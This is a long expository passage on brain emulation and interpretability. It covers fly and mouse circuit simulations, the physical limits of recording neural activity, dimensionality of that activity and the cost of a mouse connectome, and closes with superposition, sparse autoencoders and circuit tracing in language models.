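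*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026), an unreviewed preprint from October, examines whether the 50 flyvis models, which have identical wiring and were trained on the same task, work in the same way. In one test, Dhawan silenced the output of all T4 and T5 cells while each model processed eight clips of moving stripes. In 40 models, the response stayed close to normal for at most two clips. In the other ten, it stayed close to normal for at least three, including two models where it did so for six. The test is not clean, because silencing T4 and T5 removes eight of the 34 cell types that feed the read-out.

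Dhawan therefore ran a second test that ignored the read-out. It began with the light receptors, the first relay cells, T4 and T5, and added other cell types one by one until most of the T4 and T5 subtypes regained their normal tuning. The search succeeded within 15 additions in 25 models and failed in the other 25. All the successful sets included a type called Mi1, but the other types added varied. Activating only the 32 types that anatomists assign to the motion pathway was enough in just four models.

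The models also differ from the fly more than the results for the best ten suggest. Across the whole ensemble, only 190 of 400 preferred directions (eight per model) were within 45 degrees of the direction that the same cells prefer in real flies. Random directions would give about 100. Among the ten models with the lowest recorded error, 51 of 80 were that close. Liu mentions that the original study observed two groups of models with opposite preferred directions for one T4 subtype but almost the same task error.

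Reproducing an illusion turned out to be weak evidence that a model shares the fly's mechanism. Many of the flyvis models responded to the reverse-phi illusion as flies do, at least for some speeds and patterns. So did ordinary image-processing networks that Dhawan trained on the same task without any fly wiring. Flies also turn when they see certain stationary patterns of shading, and neither kind of network reproduced that.

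Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory predicts this ambiguity for networks with known connections, and their remedy, recording from a few well-chosen neurons, applies here too. Dhawan similarly suggests finding stimuli to which the 50 models respond differently, showing those stimuli to flies, and discarding the models whose predictions are wrong. The connectome is very useful for this because each model makes a separate prediction for every named cell type.

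### How much of a network a behaviour needs

If a large simulation can produce a behaviour with only a few of its neurons, those few may be easier to understand. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026), an unreviewed preprint from November, looked for such subsets by removing neurons and measuring, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the motor neurons' response deteriorated.

The preprint reports that the first attempt on a real circuit, 2,488 neurons from a map of a male fly's nerve cord, failed. Removing 276 neurons chosen by the search worsened the response by 0.49, and removing 276 at random worsened it by 0.50, so the damage depended on how many neurons were removed rather than which ones.

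Mahdavi and colleagues also tested whether neurons in the measured network depend on one another more than in a rewired one. If removing either of two neurons alone worsens performance by 0.1, and removing both worsens it by 0.6, their interaction is 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.4. The average interaction in the measured network was close to zero and slightly smaller than in the rewired one.

But the data for this circuit didn't identify the chemicals that its neurons release, so the modellers treated every synapse as excitatory. They consider the result superseded by their later simulation of the complete male nervous system, in which 27.5 per cent of the neurons are inhibitory. In that simulation, the search removed 62,844 neurons with a loss of only 0.007, while removing the same number at random produced an average loss of 0.73. The two simulations also differ in size and in how they scale the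 synapses, among other things, so the addition of inhibition may not explain the whole change. Interactions between pairs of neurons were still negligible, though slightly larger than in rewired networks.

A third test used a simulation of walking released by another group, together with a reduced circuit that still produces the rhythm. The reduced circuit has one neuron that receives the stimulus, 144 motor neurons and only three neurons in between, few enough for a person to study in detail. Mahdavi and colleagues confirmed that it produced the rhythm with all 32 sets of parameters they tried. Removing any of the three neurons stopped the rhythm every time, and replacing one with the matching cell from the other side of the body didn't restore it. The small circuit is not a full substitute for the large one, because its rhythm reportedly no longer changes speed with the stimulus. The preprint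 also emphasises that the result applies to a simulator, and a living fly might need other cells.

### A simulated mouse cortex

In November 2025 a team led by the Allen Institute and Japan's University of Electro-Communications presented a simulation of the entire mouse cortex, which is much larger than the fly simulations. It has about nine million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions, and runs on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. It also models neurons in more detail. Each cell has a branching shape, and the simulation calculates the voltage separately in many parts of it, whereas flyvis treats most neurons as a single point with one voltage.

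The mouse simulation's wiring is much less exact than the fly's. No connectome of a whole mouse cortex exists, and the MICrONS map covers only a cubic millimetre. The team used data on cell types and on which areas send fibres to which, then filled in the individual connections using statistical rules. The simulation is therefore a typical cortex assembled from averages, and it can't contain anything that a particular mouse has learned. It also leaves out changes in the synapses, chemical modulation and detailed sensory input.

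The simulation mainly shows that a supercomputer can run a cortex of this size with this much detail in each cell. Researchers hope to use such models to study how seizures or damage spread from one region to another. Activity that resembles a real cortex's would be a useful check on the parameters, but it would not be enough to show that the simulation works like a brain, because Jonas and Kording also found brain-like rhythms in a microprocessor running video games.

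The simulated mouse cortex performs no task. The flyvis models had to detect motion, and Shiu's model had to turn a taste into a movement, so researchers could silence a cell type and see whether the model could still do its task. The mouse simulation has not learned to recognise anything or choose an action, so researchers cannot yet test which of its nine million neurons a skill depends on, or how much of the detail inside each neuron that skill requires.

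## Recording: why brain activity is hard to observe in detail

Modellers could test their fly simulations because physiologists had already recorded from many of the fly's cell types. Testing a simulated mouse brain in the same way would require recordings that nobody can yet make in a living mouse. The difficulty is partly engineering and partly the physics of getting signals out of living tissue.

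### What a complete record would contain

A complete record would include every neuron's activity, measured about once a millisecond while the animal behaves normally. A spike lasts about two milliseconds and some neurons fire 500 times a second, so slower sampling would merge separate spikes or lose their order. The record would also include the strength of every synapse, which changes as the animal learns, and the levels of dopamine, neuropeptides and other modulators.

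A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. Sampling each one 1,000 times a second, at one byte per sample, would produce 70 gigabytes of activity data a second, or about 6 petabytes (6 million gigabytes) a day.

Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013) calculated in *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* that compression could reduce this a great deal. A neuron that fires five times a second has a probability *p* = 0.005 of starting a spike in any given millisecond. Recording whether it did takes an average of −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits, which is about 0.045, or 45 bits a second. For 70 million such neurons, the total is about 0.4 gigabytes a second. The activity of a neuron that fires 500 times a second can't be compressed in this way, but few neurons fire that fast. Detecting the spikes without damaging the brain is therefore a bigger obstacle than storing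 the data.

Marblestone and colleagues set two limits on recording equipment in a mouse brain. It should warm the brain by no more than 2°C, which allows about 40 milliwatts of heat (the brain itself runs on about 15), and take up no more than 1 per cent of the brain's volume. They call both limits first approximations, and the second is a guess.

### Electrodes

An electrode in the fluid between neurons picks up a small change in voltage when a nearby neuron spikes. It can time spikes to well under a millisecond and can reach deep structures. However, the signal shrinks with distance, roughly in proportion to e^(−*r*/28), where *r* is the distance in micrometres. If a neuron right beside the electrode produces a signal 100 times as strong as the noise, the signal falls to the noise level at about 130 micrometres (28 × ln 100). Reducing the electrode's noise tenfold would extend its range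 only to about 190 micrometres.

In mouse cortex, a sphere with a radius of 130 micrometres contains about 800 neurons. Their spikes have similar shapes and overlap, so nobody can distinguish all 800 neurons using the voltage trace from a single electrode. If each neuron fires five two-millisecond spikes a second, about eight are spiking at any moment. Marblestone and colleagues estimated that software could separate about ten neurons per electrode at best, so recording a whole mouse brain would take about 7.5 million electrodes.

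The useful range may be even shorter. *Validating silicon polytrodes with paired juxtacellular recordings* compared recordings from silicon electrodes with those from a second electrode placed right against a known cell, and found no large spikes from cells more than 48 micrometres away. It also discusses why imaging studies report about half of neurons as active, while electrode studies report fewer than 10 per cent. Electrodes may miss cells that spike rarely or produce weak signals.

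Wires also have to fit between the cells. If 7.5 million wires averaging 4 millimetres in length were to fill no more than 1 per cent of the brain's volume, each could be only about 0.4 micrometres thick. Carbon-fibre electrodes are 6.8 micrometres thick, and 7.5 million of them would take up more than twice the volume of the brain. Even a few can affect nearby neurons. *Post-explant profiling of subcellular-scale carbon fiber intracortical electrodes and surrounding neurons* reports 18 per cent fewer neurons per unit of volume around such fibres in rats, and the remaining neurons were stretched.

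Some engineers are more hopeful. Kleinfeld, Luan and colleagues (2019), in *Can One Concurrently Record Electrical Spikes from Every Neuron*, argue that rigid electrodes made from existing but unconventional materials could record from essentially every neuron in the cortex. Marblestone and colleagues also think chip-making methods could produce thin enough wires. But thin wires buckle as they enter the brain, and millions of them could block enough blood vessels to cause a stroke. Recording every neuron in a mouse's cortex would also cover only about 8.6 million neurons and miss the roughly 52 million in its cerebellum.

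Today's best probes record from a few thousand neurons at most. They don't show what type of cell produced each spike or where that cell belongs in a wiring diagram. They also miss voltage changes too small to cause a spike, though these are part of how a neuron combines its inputs. An electrode inside the cell can measure these changes, but according to *Linking brain activity across scales with simultaneous opto- and electrophysiology*, researchers can do this in living brains only for single cells.

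### Calcium and voltage imaging

Calcium imaging, which Randi's team used in worms and the MICrONS teams used in a mouse, covers many more neurons. But the calcium that makes the indicator protein glow takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to fall after a spike, so the glow from one spike runs into the next. Suppose each spike adds one unit of brightness, which then halves every 50 milliseconds. A neuron that fires at 0 and 6 milliseconds and one that fires at 2 and 4 milliseconds both have a brightness of 1.04 at 50 milliseconds, so they look the same in an image taken then.

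Brain tissue is also cloudy. Visible light typically travels only 25 to 200 micrometres before it scatters, so an ordinary microscope can't locate the source of light from deeper than a few hundred micrometres. Two-photon microscopes partly solve this by using infrared light, which scatters less. The protein glows only where two infrared photons reach it almost simultaneously. This happens almost only at the laser's focus, so the detected light can be attributed to that point, however much it scattered on the way out. This extends the range to a little over a millimetre, but the mouse brain is several millimetres deep.

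But the laser has to visit each spot in turn. At 0.1 microseconds per move, a single beam would take ten seconds to visit 100 million spots, which is 10,000 times too slow. Many beams could work at once, but each adds heat. Marblestone and colleagues assumed one pulse of 0.1 billionths of a joule per neuron per millisecond. That comes to 10 watts for 100 million neurons, or 250 times their limit. Much brighter indicators would work with weaker pulses, and some existing light-emitting particles might reduce the total to about 100 milliwatts.

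Voltage imaging replaces the calcium indicator with a molecule that responds to the voltage across the cell membrane, so it can follow single spikes. But very little light arrives in a millisecond, which makes a spike hard to detect. Photons arrive at random, so the background fluctuates, and Marblestone and colleagues cite a rule that reliably detecting a spike takes about 3√(2*N*) extra photons when the background supplies *N*. If the background supplies 10,000 photons in 100 milliseconds, a signal that lasts that long has to add 424, an increase of 4 per cent. In a single millisecond the background supplies only 100, and the spike has to add 42, an increase of 42 per cent. A stronger laser produces more photons, but it also heats the tissue and bleaches (destroys) the glowing molecules faster.

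### Functional MRI

Functional MRI works through the intact skull and covers the whole human brain. It detects changes in the oxygen content of blood, which lag neural activity by seconds. Each measurement averages over a small block of tissue called a voxel. The human brain has about 80 billion neurons in 1,200 cubic centimetres, so a voxel one millimetre across contains about 67,000 neurons on average. If half of them become more active and the other half less active by the same amount, the average doesn't change.

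A different contrast agent might avoid the dependence on blood flow. But the movement of water molecules would still limit the resolution to about 40 micrometres, or around six neurons per voxel in mouse cortex. The time the molecules' magnetisation takes to recover would also limit ordinary scans to about ten a second.

### The best recordings so far

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) collects the leading results for several animals. The table combines its figures with Marblestone and colleagues' estimate for functional MRI.

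| Method | Species | Neurons recorded | Time resolution | Depth or coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | Mouse | Hundreds to a few thousand | Under 1 millisecond | Any depth, but only close to the probe |
| Calcium imaging | Mouse | Up to 1 million | 2 images a second | Upper surface of the cortex |
| Calcium imaging (MICrONS) | Mouse | About 75,000, over 14 sessions | 6–10 images a second | Layers 2 to 5 of the visual cortex |
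| Calcium imaging | Zebrafish larva | More than 70,000 | About 1 image a second | Nearly the whole brain |
| Voltage imaging | Zebrafish larva | 25,000–33,000, in one fish | More than 200 images a second | A quarter to a third of the brain's neurons |
| Calcium imaging | *C. elegans* | About 150 | 1.7 images a second | The head |
| Functional MRI | Human | No single neurons | About 1 second | Whole brain |

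The largest mouse recording samples a million neurons twice a second, which gives about 2 million readings a second. Voltage imaging in the fish collects about 6 million, and an electrode recording of 3,000 neurons sampled every millisecond would collect 3 million. A full record of the mouse brain would need 70 billion readings a second, so all three methods fall short by a factor of more than 10,000. Most large imaging experiments also hold the animal's head still, which prevents much of its natural behaviour.

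### Nearly whole brains: fish and worms

Zebrafish larvae avoid many of these problems because their brains are transparent and less than a millimetre long. A light-sheet microscope illuminates one thin slice from the side while a camera photographs all of it, so a laser doesn't have to scan the neurons one at a time. Young larvae also take in oxygen through their skin, so they can stay awake while a gel holds their heads still.

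One of the largest datasets, ZAPBench, contains about two hours of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish. The fish saw moving patterns, flashes of light and other scenes in nine conditions. Electrodes on its motor nerves detected when it tried to swim, and the scene moved accordingly. Researchers are also mapping the same fish's connectome, which Zanichelli and colleagues expected about a year after their report. Modellers would then have both the wiring and the activity of nearly all of one vertebrate brain.

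But the recording captured only about one image a second, and some motor neurons in zebrafish embryos fire in bursts at 40 to 50 spikes a second. The fish can also see the microscope's light, which may affect how it responds to the scenes. Imaging with infrared two-photon light avoids this problem, but it captured only 52,000 neurons at the same speed. Freely swimming fish are harder to follow because they dart at up to 10 centimetres a second and can turn at 600 degrees a second. Microscopes that track a fish by moving its chamber make it swim more slowly and cover less distance.

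In the worm, researchers can record about half the nervous system while the animal crawls. Slow imaging probably loses less information in the worm than in a fish, since most worm neurons don't seem to spike. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons simultaneously with single-neuron resolution. Adult flies are particularly difficult to image because air-filled tubes and fat in their brains interfere with the light.

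Chemical signals are even harder to measure. Researchers have tested sensors for dopamine, noradrenaline and several other transmitters in zebrafish, but the fish's brain has more than 100 neuropeptides, and sensors for these remain a challenge. The large-scale methods in the table also don't measure the strength of individual synapses.

### Why watching is not enough

Even a perfect recording of two brain areas may not show how they affect each other. A team in Lausanne and Vienna illustrated this with two areas, A and B, that are always either both active or both silent. In one possible circuit, an outside signal activates A, and A activates B. In another, each area receives its own outside signal, and the areas activate each other.

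Suppose that in the first circuit A receives its signal in 75 per cent of trials, and that in the second each area receives its own signal independently in 50 per cent. Both areas in the second circuit stay silent only when neither signal arrives, in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent of trials. Both circuits are active in the other 75 per cent, so counting active and silent trials can never distinguish them. If the experimenter silences B, however, A remains active in 75 per cent of trials in the first circuit but in only 50 per cent in the second.

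Faster recordings might help by showing which area became active first, but an unrecorded third area could still activate A first and B a few milliseconds later.

Experimenters can silence or activate chosen neurons with light, a technique called optogenetics, and watch how the others respond, as Randi's team did in the worm.

But experiments on single neurons can miss the effects of combinations. If either of two neurons can trigger an escape, silencing one doesn't prevent it, so each looks unimportant until the experimenter silences both. A network of *n* neurons has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ possible subsets. A network of 300 neurons therefore has 44,850 pairs, about 4.5 million groups of three, and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For a mouse with 70 million neurons, testing just the pairs at one per second would take about 78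 million years.

In *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, Ramaswamy (2019) argues that no method of choosing experiments can always make most of these unnecessary. One task he analyses is finding the smallest group of neurons that can still produce a behaviour when all the others are silent. He shows that a method that solved such tasks quickly for every circuit would also quickly solve the NP-complete problems, a large class of hard computing problems. He concludes that, unless P = NP, the number of experiments must sometimes grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if the connectome is known. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt. Strictly, ruling out all slower-than-exponential growth takes a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

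The result concerns the worst case, and real brains may be easier. But experimenters have very little time. A mouse lives for two to three years, or 63 to 95 million seconds, so one experiment per second throughout its life would allow only about one per neuron. At the same rate, a human lifetime would allow far fewer than one per neuron.

### Predicting the effects of silencing in mice

A model fitted to ordinary recordings could help experimenters choose which neurons to stimulate, if it correctly predicts the effects. The Lausanne and Vienna team tested this on data from mice that had learned a simple task. If a whisker moved, the mouse had to wait about a second for a tone and then lick a spout to get water. The original experimenters had recorded 6,182 units, most of them presumably single neurons, from 12 brain areas in 18 mice. In other sessions they had silenced one area at a time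 and recorded only how often the mice licked.

The team chose 1,500 neurons from six areas and trained artificial networks to reproduce their activity, with one artificial neuron for each real one. One kind of network had a standard design in which any neuron could excite or inhibit any other. The other kind had spiking neurons and followed some basic facts of anatomy. In these networks, each neuron either only excites or only inhibits its targets, inhibitory neurons connect only within their own area, and connections between areas are sparse. The team did not use any data from the silencing experiments to train either kind.

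The standard networks matched normal activity better, but the anatomical networks better predicted the effect of silencing an area. The anatomical networks' average error in predicting the change in licking was 16 percentage points. In an earlier test on simulated circuits, where the team knew the right answer, the errors were 7 points for the anatomical networks and 48.5 for the standard ones. The rules about excitation and local inhibition accounted for most of the improvement, and adding spikes contributed little. A model can therefore match passive recordings more closely while representing cause and effect less accurately, and even very coarse knowledge of the wiring can help correct this.

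The anatomical networks still underestimated the effects of silencing three of the six areas. They also predicted how silencing whole areas affects a single behaviour, which is much easier than predicting the effect of stimulating a few chosen neurons.

The team proposed a way to choose such neurons. In a fitted network, one can easily calculate how much a small push to each neuron would change jaw movement. If the values for three neurons are 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, pushing all three equally changes the movement by 0.2 units, while pushing only the first two changes it by 0.4. In simulations, targeting the 20 neurons with the highest values increased jaw movement, and targeting those with the lowest reduced it. But the simulations used another fitted network in place of the mouse, so they don't show that the method would work in an animal.

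### Does activity have few dimensions?

Experimenters may not need to record every neuron. In Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory, the number they need depends on the dimensionality of the activity, or how many independent patterns it contains. *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* analysed simulated networks and recordings from monkey visual cortex, and concluded that tens of neurons were enough to identify the main patterns they shared with larger parts of the network.

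A common measure of dimensionality is the participation ratio. If the independent patterns have variances *λ*₁, *λ*₂ and so on, then

*D* = (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂ + …)²/(*λ*₁² + *λ*₂² + …)

Three patterns with equal variance give a *D* of 3. If their variances are 8, 1 and 1, *D* is 100/66, or about 1.5, because the first pattern accounts for most of the variance.

Even weak correlations between neurons keep the dimensionality *D* small. For *N* neurons with equal variance, *D* = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*c*), where *c* is the average squared correlation between pairs. If *c* is 0.01, *D* is about 50 for 100 neurons, 91 for 1,000 and just under 100 for a million. *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* reports that *D* levels off in this way in recordings. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* extrapolates from electrode recordings and finds that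 dimensionality grows more slowly than the number of neurons.

Other recordings are less encouraging. *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity* (Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera, 2016) found that dimensionality in the sensory cortex of rats grew in proportion to the number of neurons recorded. It grew faster between trials than when the rats were responding to a stimulus, so experiments built around one simple task may underestimate how varied the activity can be. A study of head-fixed mice behaving spontaneously also found that dimensionality did not level off. *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* suggests this can happen when the recorded neurons are close together and have related functions, in which case adding neurons from further away keeps adding new patterns.

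The participation ratio also gives little weight to small patterns, which may matter. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that the variance of responses to natural scenes falls off gradually, as a power law, over nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions. If there are 10,000 patterns and the *n*th has a variance of 1/*n*, the first 100 account for only 53 per cent of the total. The small patterns could be noise, since *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* reports that noise follows power laws too. But many of the patterns in the human study were shared between people, which would be hard to explain if they were noise.

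How much a sample of neurons can reveal therefore depends on the question. A few hundred neurons may be enough to follow the broad course of a movement or a decision, but they would probably not include a cell like the one that responded to Halle Berry, which is silent most of the time and adds almost nothing to the total variance. If such cells store much of what a brain has learned, a low-dimensional summary could omit most of that knowledge even if it predicted most of the activity.

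### What a mouse connectome would cost

Mapping a brain's wiring is easier in one respect, because the tissue is dead and can be imaged slowly. The main limits are money and labour. *Building Brains on a Computer*, published by Asimov Press, cites a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, which estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run continuously for about five years, producing some 500 petabytes of images. Checking and correcting the computer's tracing of the neurons would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years.

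According to the essay, new methods have reduced this to about $100 million and five years. One method swells the tissue to 20 times its normal size, so ordinary light microscopes can show the connections. Another gives neurons different combinations of proteins, which appear as different colours and make the cells easier to trace. The third is PATHFINDER, software from Google that helps proofread the tracing.

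That estimate looks optimistic, because it works out at about $1.40 per neuron, while Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of recent zebrafish work at roughly $100 per neuron. At $100 each, 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, close to the lower end of the Wellcome estimate. *Building Brains on a Computer* gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. At that rate, 420 cubic millimetres of mouse brain would take more than six million hours, so PATHFINDER would have to run in parallel on a very large scale or become much faster.

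Like any connectome, the finished map would show the synapses at a single moment, but not neural activity or the changing levels of modulators such as dopamine. Modellers would still have to estimate how strong the synapses are and how readily each neuron fires. Swelling the tissue preserves some clues to both, because researchers can label particular proteins before imaging it.

Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete maps of large brains to arrive long before complete recordings. They therefore propose learning how wiring and molecules determine activity in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure far more of both, and using that knowledge to fill in what is missing for the mouse. It is uncertain whether this knowledge will transfer. Most worm neurons don't spike, fish larvae are only a few days old when researchers record from them, and neither animal has a cerebral cortex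 like a mouse's.

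## Language models and brains compared as objects of study

An artificial network's activity consists of numbers in a computer's memory, so anyone who runs the network can save all of them without the wires, lasers or heat involved in recording a brain. Yet the people who build language models still can't explain how the models work. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares them to a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how it works.

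### What complete access provides

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, listed the advantages of studying artificial networks in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). A researcher can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and find the same neurons unchanged the next day. The researcher also knows the exact sign and strength of every connection, and can silence any neuron, force it to activate, or change a single weight. Laboratories can share one network, so a researcher who reads about an interesting neuron can examine it directly. For example, Olah and his collaborators all know which neuron in the vision network InceptionV1 detects cars.

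Complete access also helps investigators construct inputs to find out what a neuron detects. A neuron that responds to pictures of dogs might detect a whole head, an ear, or something that tends to appear with dogs. Investigators start with random noise and repeatedly adjust the picture in whatever way most increases the neuron's activity. If the result contains only an eye, the neuron mainly detects eyes. Neuroscientists have tried this with an artificial network that predicts a real neuron's responses, but Olah points out that the picture may then contain things that excite only the artificial network and not the real neuron.

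One of Olah's advantages, having fewer different neurons to study, applies mainly to vision networks. Convolutional networks repeat their weights across the image, so the early layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 different neurons, while the human primary visual cortex has about 150 million. A language model uses the same weights for every word in a text, but the neurons within a layer differ from one another, and a large model has millions of them.

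Brains also have some advantages as objects of study. Axons take up space and use energy, so most pairs of neurons have no direct connection. In the worm, only about 3 per cent of the possible connections exist. *The case for radical optimism about interpretability* adds that long or widespread computations use more energy, which favours keeping each one concentrated in space and time. Neurons also differ in shape, chemistry and active genes, which provides clues to their roles. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, mention that the fly may have more than a thousand types of neuron. They also expect comparisons between species to help, because a circuit that recurs in distantly related animals may be a basic building block.

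| | Artificial network | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Every neuron, for any number of inputs | A small share of the neurons, with noise |
| Connections | All of them, with exact signs and strengths | Maps of small animals or small pieces, with strengths estimated |
| Repeating an experiment | Exactly the same starting state each time | The animal learns, tires and ages |
| Interventions | Any neuron or weight, with an exact undo | Mostly cells that light, drugs or electrodes can reach |
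| Sharing the specimen | Perfect copies | Every brain is different |
| Density of connections | Usually every neuron in a layer to all in the next | Sparse, and mostly local |
| Types of neuron | Few | Hundreds or thousands |
| Position as a clue | Order within a layer is usually arbitrary | Regions have similar places and roles across individuals |
| Related systems to compare | Networks trained again or at other sizes | Other species, ages and individuals |

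Brains and artificial networks are more evenly matched in the last row than they appear. Olah notes in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021) that the same features, meaning properties that a network represents internally, form repeatedly in separately trained vision networks. He compares this to convergent evolution, as when bats and dolphins both evolved echolocation. Engineers can train as many related networks as they can afford, whereas biologists can only study the species that exist. But engineers can't compare their networks by cell type, which is how biologists often recognise the same neuron in two animals.

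### Superposition: more features than neurons

Complete access to a language model is not enough to explain how it works, because most of its neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation for these mixed responses is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

Suppose a network has two neurons and has to represent three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature its own pattern of activity across both neurons:

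A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A negative number here means activity below the resting level. The three patterns, drawn as arrows, point 120 degrees apart. To check for a feature, a later part of the network multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in the feature's pattern, adds the results, and treats a negative total as zero. When only A is present, the activity is (1, 0). The check for A gives 1, and the checks for B and C both give −0.5, which becomes zero, so the two neurons have represented three features without error.

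The scheme works less well when features occur together. If A and B are both present, their patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87). The checks give about 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and zero for C, which are the right features at half strength. If all three are present, the patterns cancel and the activity is (0, 0), the same as when no features are present.

This matters less when the features are rare. If each is present half the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together on half of all inputs, but if each is present 1 per cent of the time, this happens on only about 3 inputs in 10,000. Most things a language model has to represent, such as Hebrew text or a particular chemical, are absent from most sentences, so superposition causes little interference.

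Packing in more features risks confusing them. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example in which "dog" and "heart" together look like "apple". With five evenly spaced features in two neurons, neighbouring patterns are 72 degrees apart. If "apple" lies between "dog" and "heart" and only those two are present, the check for "apple" gives 0.62, while the checks for the other two give 0.19 each.

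The essay also describes a network that Anthropic trained to store 400 features with 30 neurons. When many features were present at once, the network stored one feature per neuron and left out the rest. As features became rarer, it stored more of them in the same neurons.

Superposition undermines methods that assume single neurons are meaningful. In the three-feature example, the first neuron falls to the same level for B and C, while the second rises for B and falls for C. Someone who recorded only the second neuron would call it a detector for B, but silencing it would damage the network's handling of both B and C, without affecting A.

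### Choosing the unit

If neurons are the wrong unit of analysis, investigators need a better one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares interpreting a neural network to reverse engineering a computer program from its binary code. The weights correspond to the program, and the investigator has to find the program's variables to understand its steps. In a network, a variable could be any direction in the space of neural activity, and even two neurons allow infinitely many directions.

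Larger parts of a language model, such as whole layers, are easier to find, but Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) say in *Circuit Tracing* that each one plays many unrelated roles, so they look for features instead. The usual tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the first one's activity with a few features at a time.

A sparse autoencoder takes the activity *h* of a group of neurons, calculates the strength *f* of each of a much larger number of possible features, and tries to rebuild the original activity from them:

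*f* = max(0, *Wh* − *b*)

*ĥ* = *Df*

Here *W* and *D* are tables of weights, *b* sets a threshold for each feature, and *ĥ* is the rebuilt activity. Training minimises

|*h* − *ĥ*|² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term penalises mistakes in the rebuilt activity, and the second penalises the use of many features. The number *λ* sets the balance between them. In the example, the autoencoder could describe the activity (1, 0) as one unit of A, or as two units of A plus one each of B and C, because B and C together make (−1, 0). Both descriptions are exact, but the feature strengths add up to 1 in the first and 4 in the second, so the penalty favours the first, which uses only the feature that is actually present.

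The second term and the simple formula for *f* also introduce errors. If an autoencoder in the example uses the same patterns for *W* and *D* and has no thresholds, it represents A and B together as half a unit of each, so it rebuilds only half of the activity.

After training, people label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers split the activity of a layer with 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and nutrition statements. A person rated features and neurons without knowing which were which, and found the features much easier to interpret.

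The autoencoder doesn't provide a definitive list of features, because the investigator chooses the maximum number. Olah had already reported a similar kind of splitting in his 2021 note on biology. As vision networks grew, a detector for places where coarse texture meets fine texture became several more specialised detectors in some of the largest networks. A bigger dictionary of features may likewise split one feature into several, and we can't tell from the network's weights which level of detail is right.

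The amount of material is another difficulty. Ameisen and colleagues trained a variant of this method with up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. At one minute per feature, a person would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years, to check all 30 million. Software can suggest labels, but a list of labels doesn't explain how the features interact.

### Tracing an acronym through a language model

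A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. In every layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. A small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each token's numbers separately. Ameisen and colleagues wanted to trace how the features in these lists produce one another, and finally the model's next token. They did this in an 18-layer model as follows:

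1. They trained a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the MLPs will put out from what goes into them. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.
2. They ran a prompt through the original model and recorded its attention patterns, which specify how much information each token receives from each of the others.
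3. They replaced the MLPs with the transcoder's features, kept the recorded attention patterns fixed, and added a correction wherever the features gave the wrong output.
4. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later one, by multiplying the first feature's activity by the weight between the two. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which on that prompt.
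5. They removed the parts of the graph that had little effect on the answer, then labelled and grouped the remaining features.
6. They changed the activity of some features in the original model and checked whether other features and the output changed as the graph predicted.

The corrections in step 3 appear in the graph as error nodes. Suppose three features have activities of 2, 1 and 3, and their weights onto a fourth feature are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. They contribute 1, 0.8 and 0.6 to its input. If an error node adds 0.6, the input totals 3, and a fifth of it is unexplained. An error node has no incoming connections in the graph, so nobody can trace it further back.

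One of the prompts was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model could not have memorised its acronym. In the graph, features for "Digital" activate features that promote a D as the next letter. Features for "Analytics" promote an A in the following position, and those for "Group" promote a G after that. All of these activate features that promote the whole token "DAG". The three words also influence the output directly, through attention. Other features represent being inside an acronym, and inside one that starts with N.

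This is a readable account of several steps, but it leaves out the model's equivalent of deciding which words to take letters from. That step probably lies in the attention patterns, which Ameisen and colleagues' method takes as given and doesn't explain. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, although it supplies the N that is already there. They suspect that it mainly affects where attention goes.

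The graph includes error corrections that make its output match the model's exactly, so the match is no evidence that the features are right. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes this local replacement from a full replacement, which uses the transcoder's features without corrections and is therefore a better test of the features. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the full replacement predicted the same next token as the original model on 50 per cent of a varied set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded prompts on which the model was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident, so the rate on ordinary text would probably be higher.

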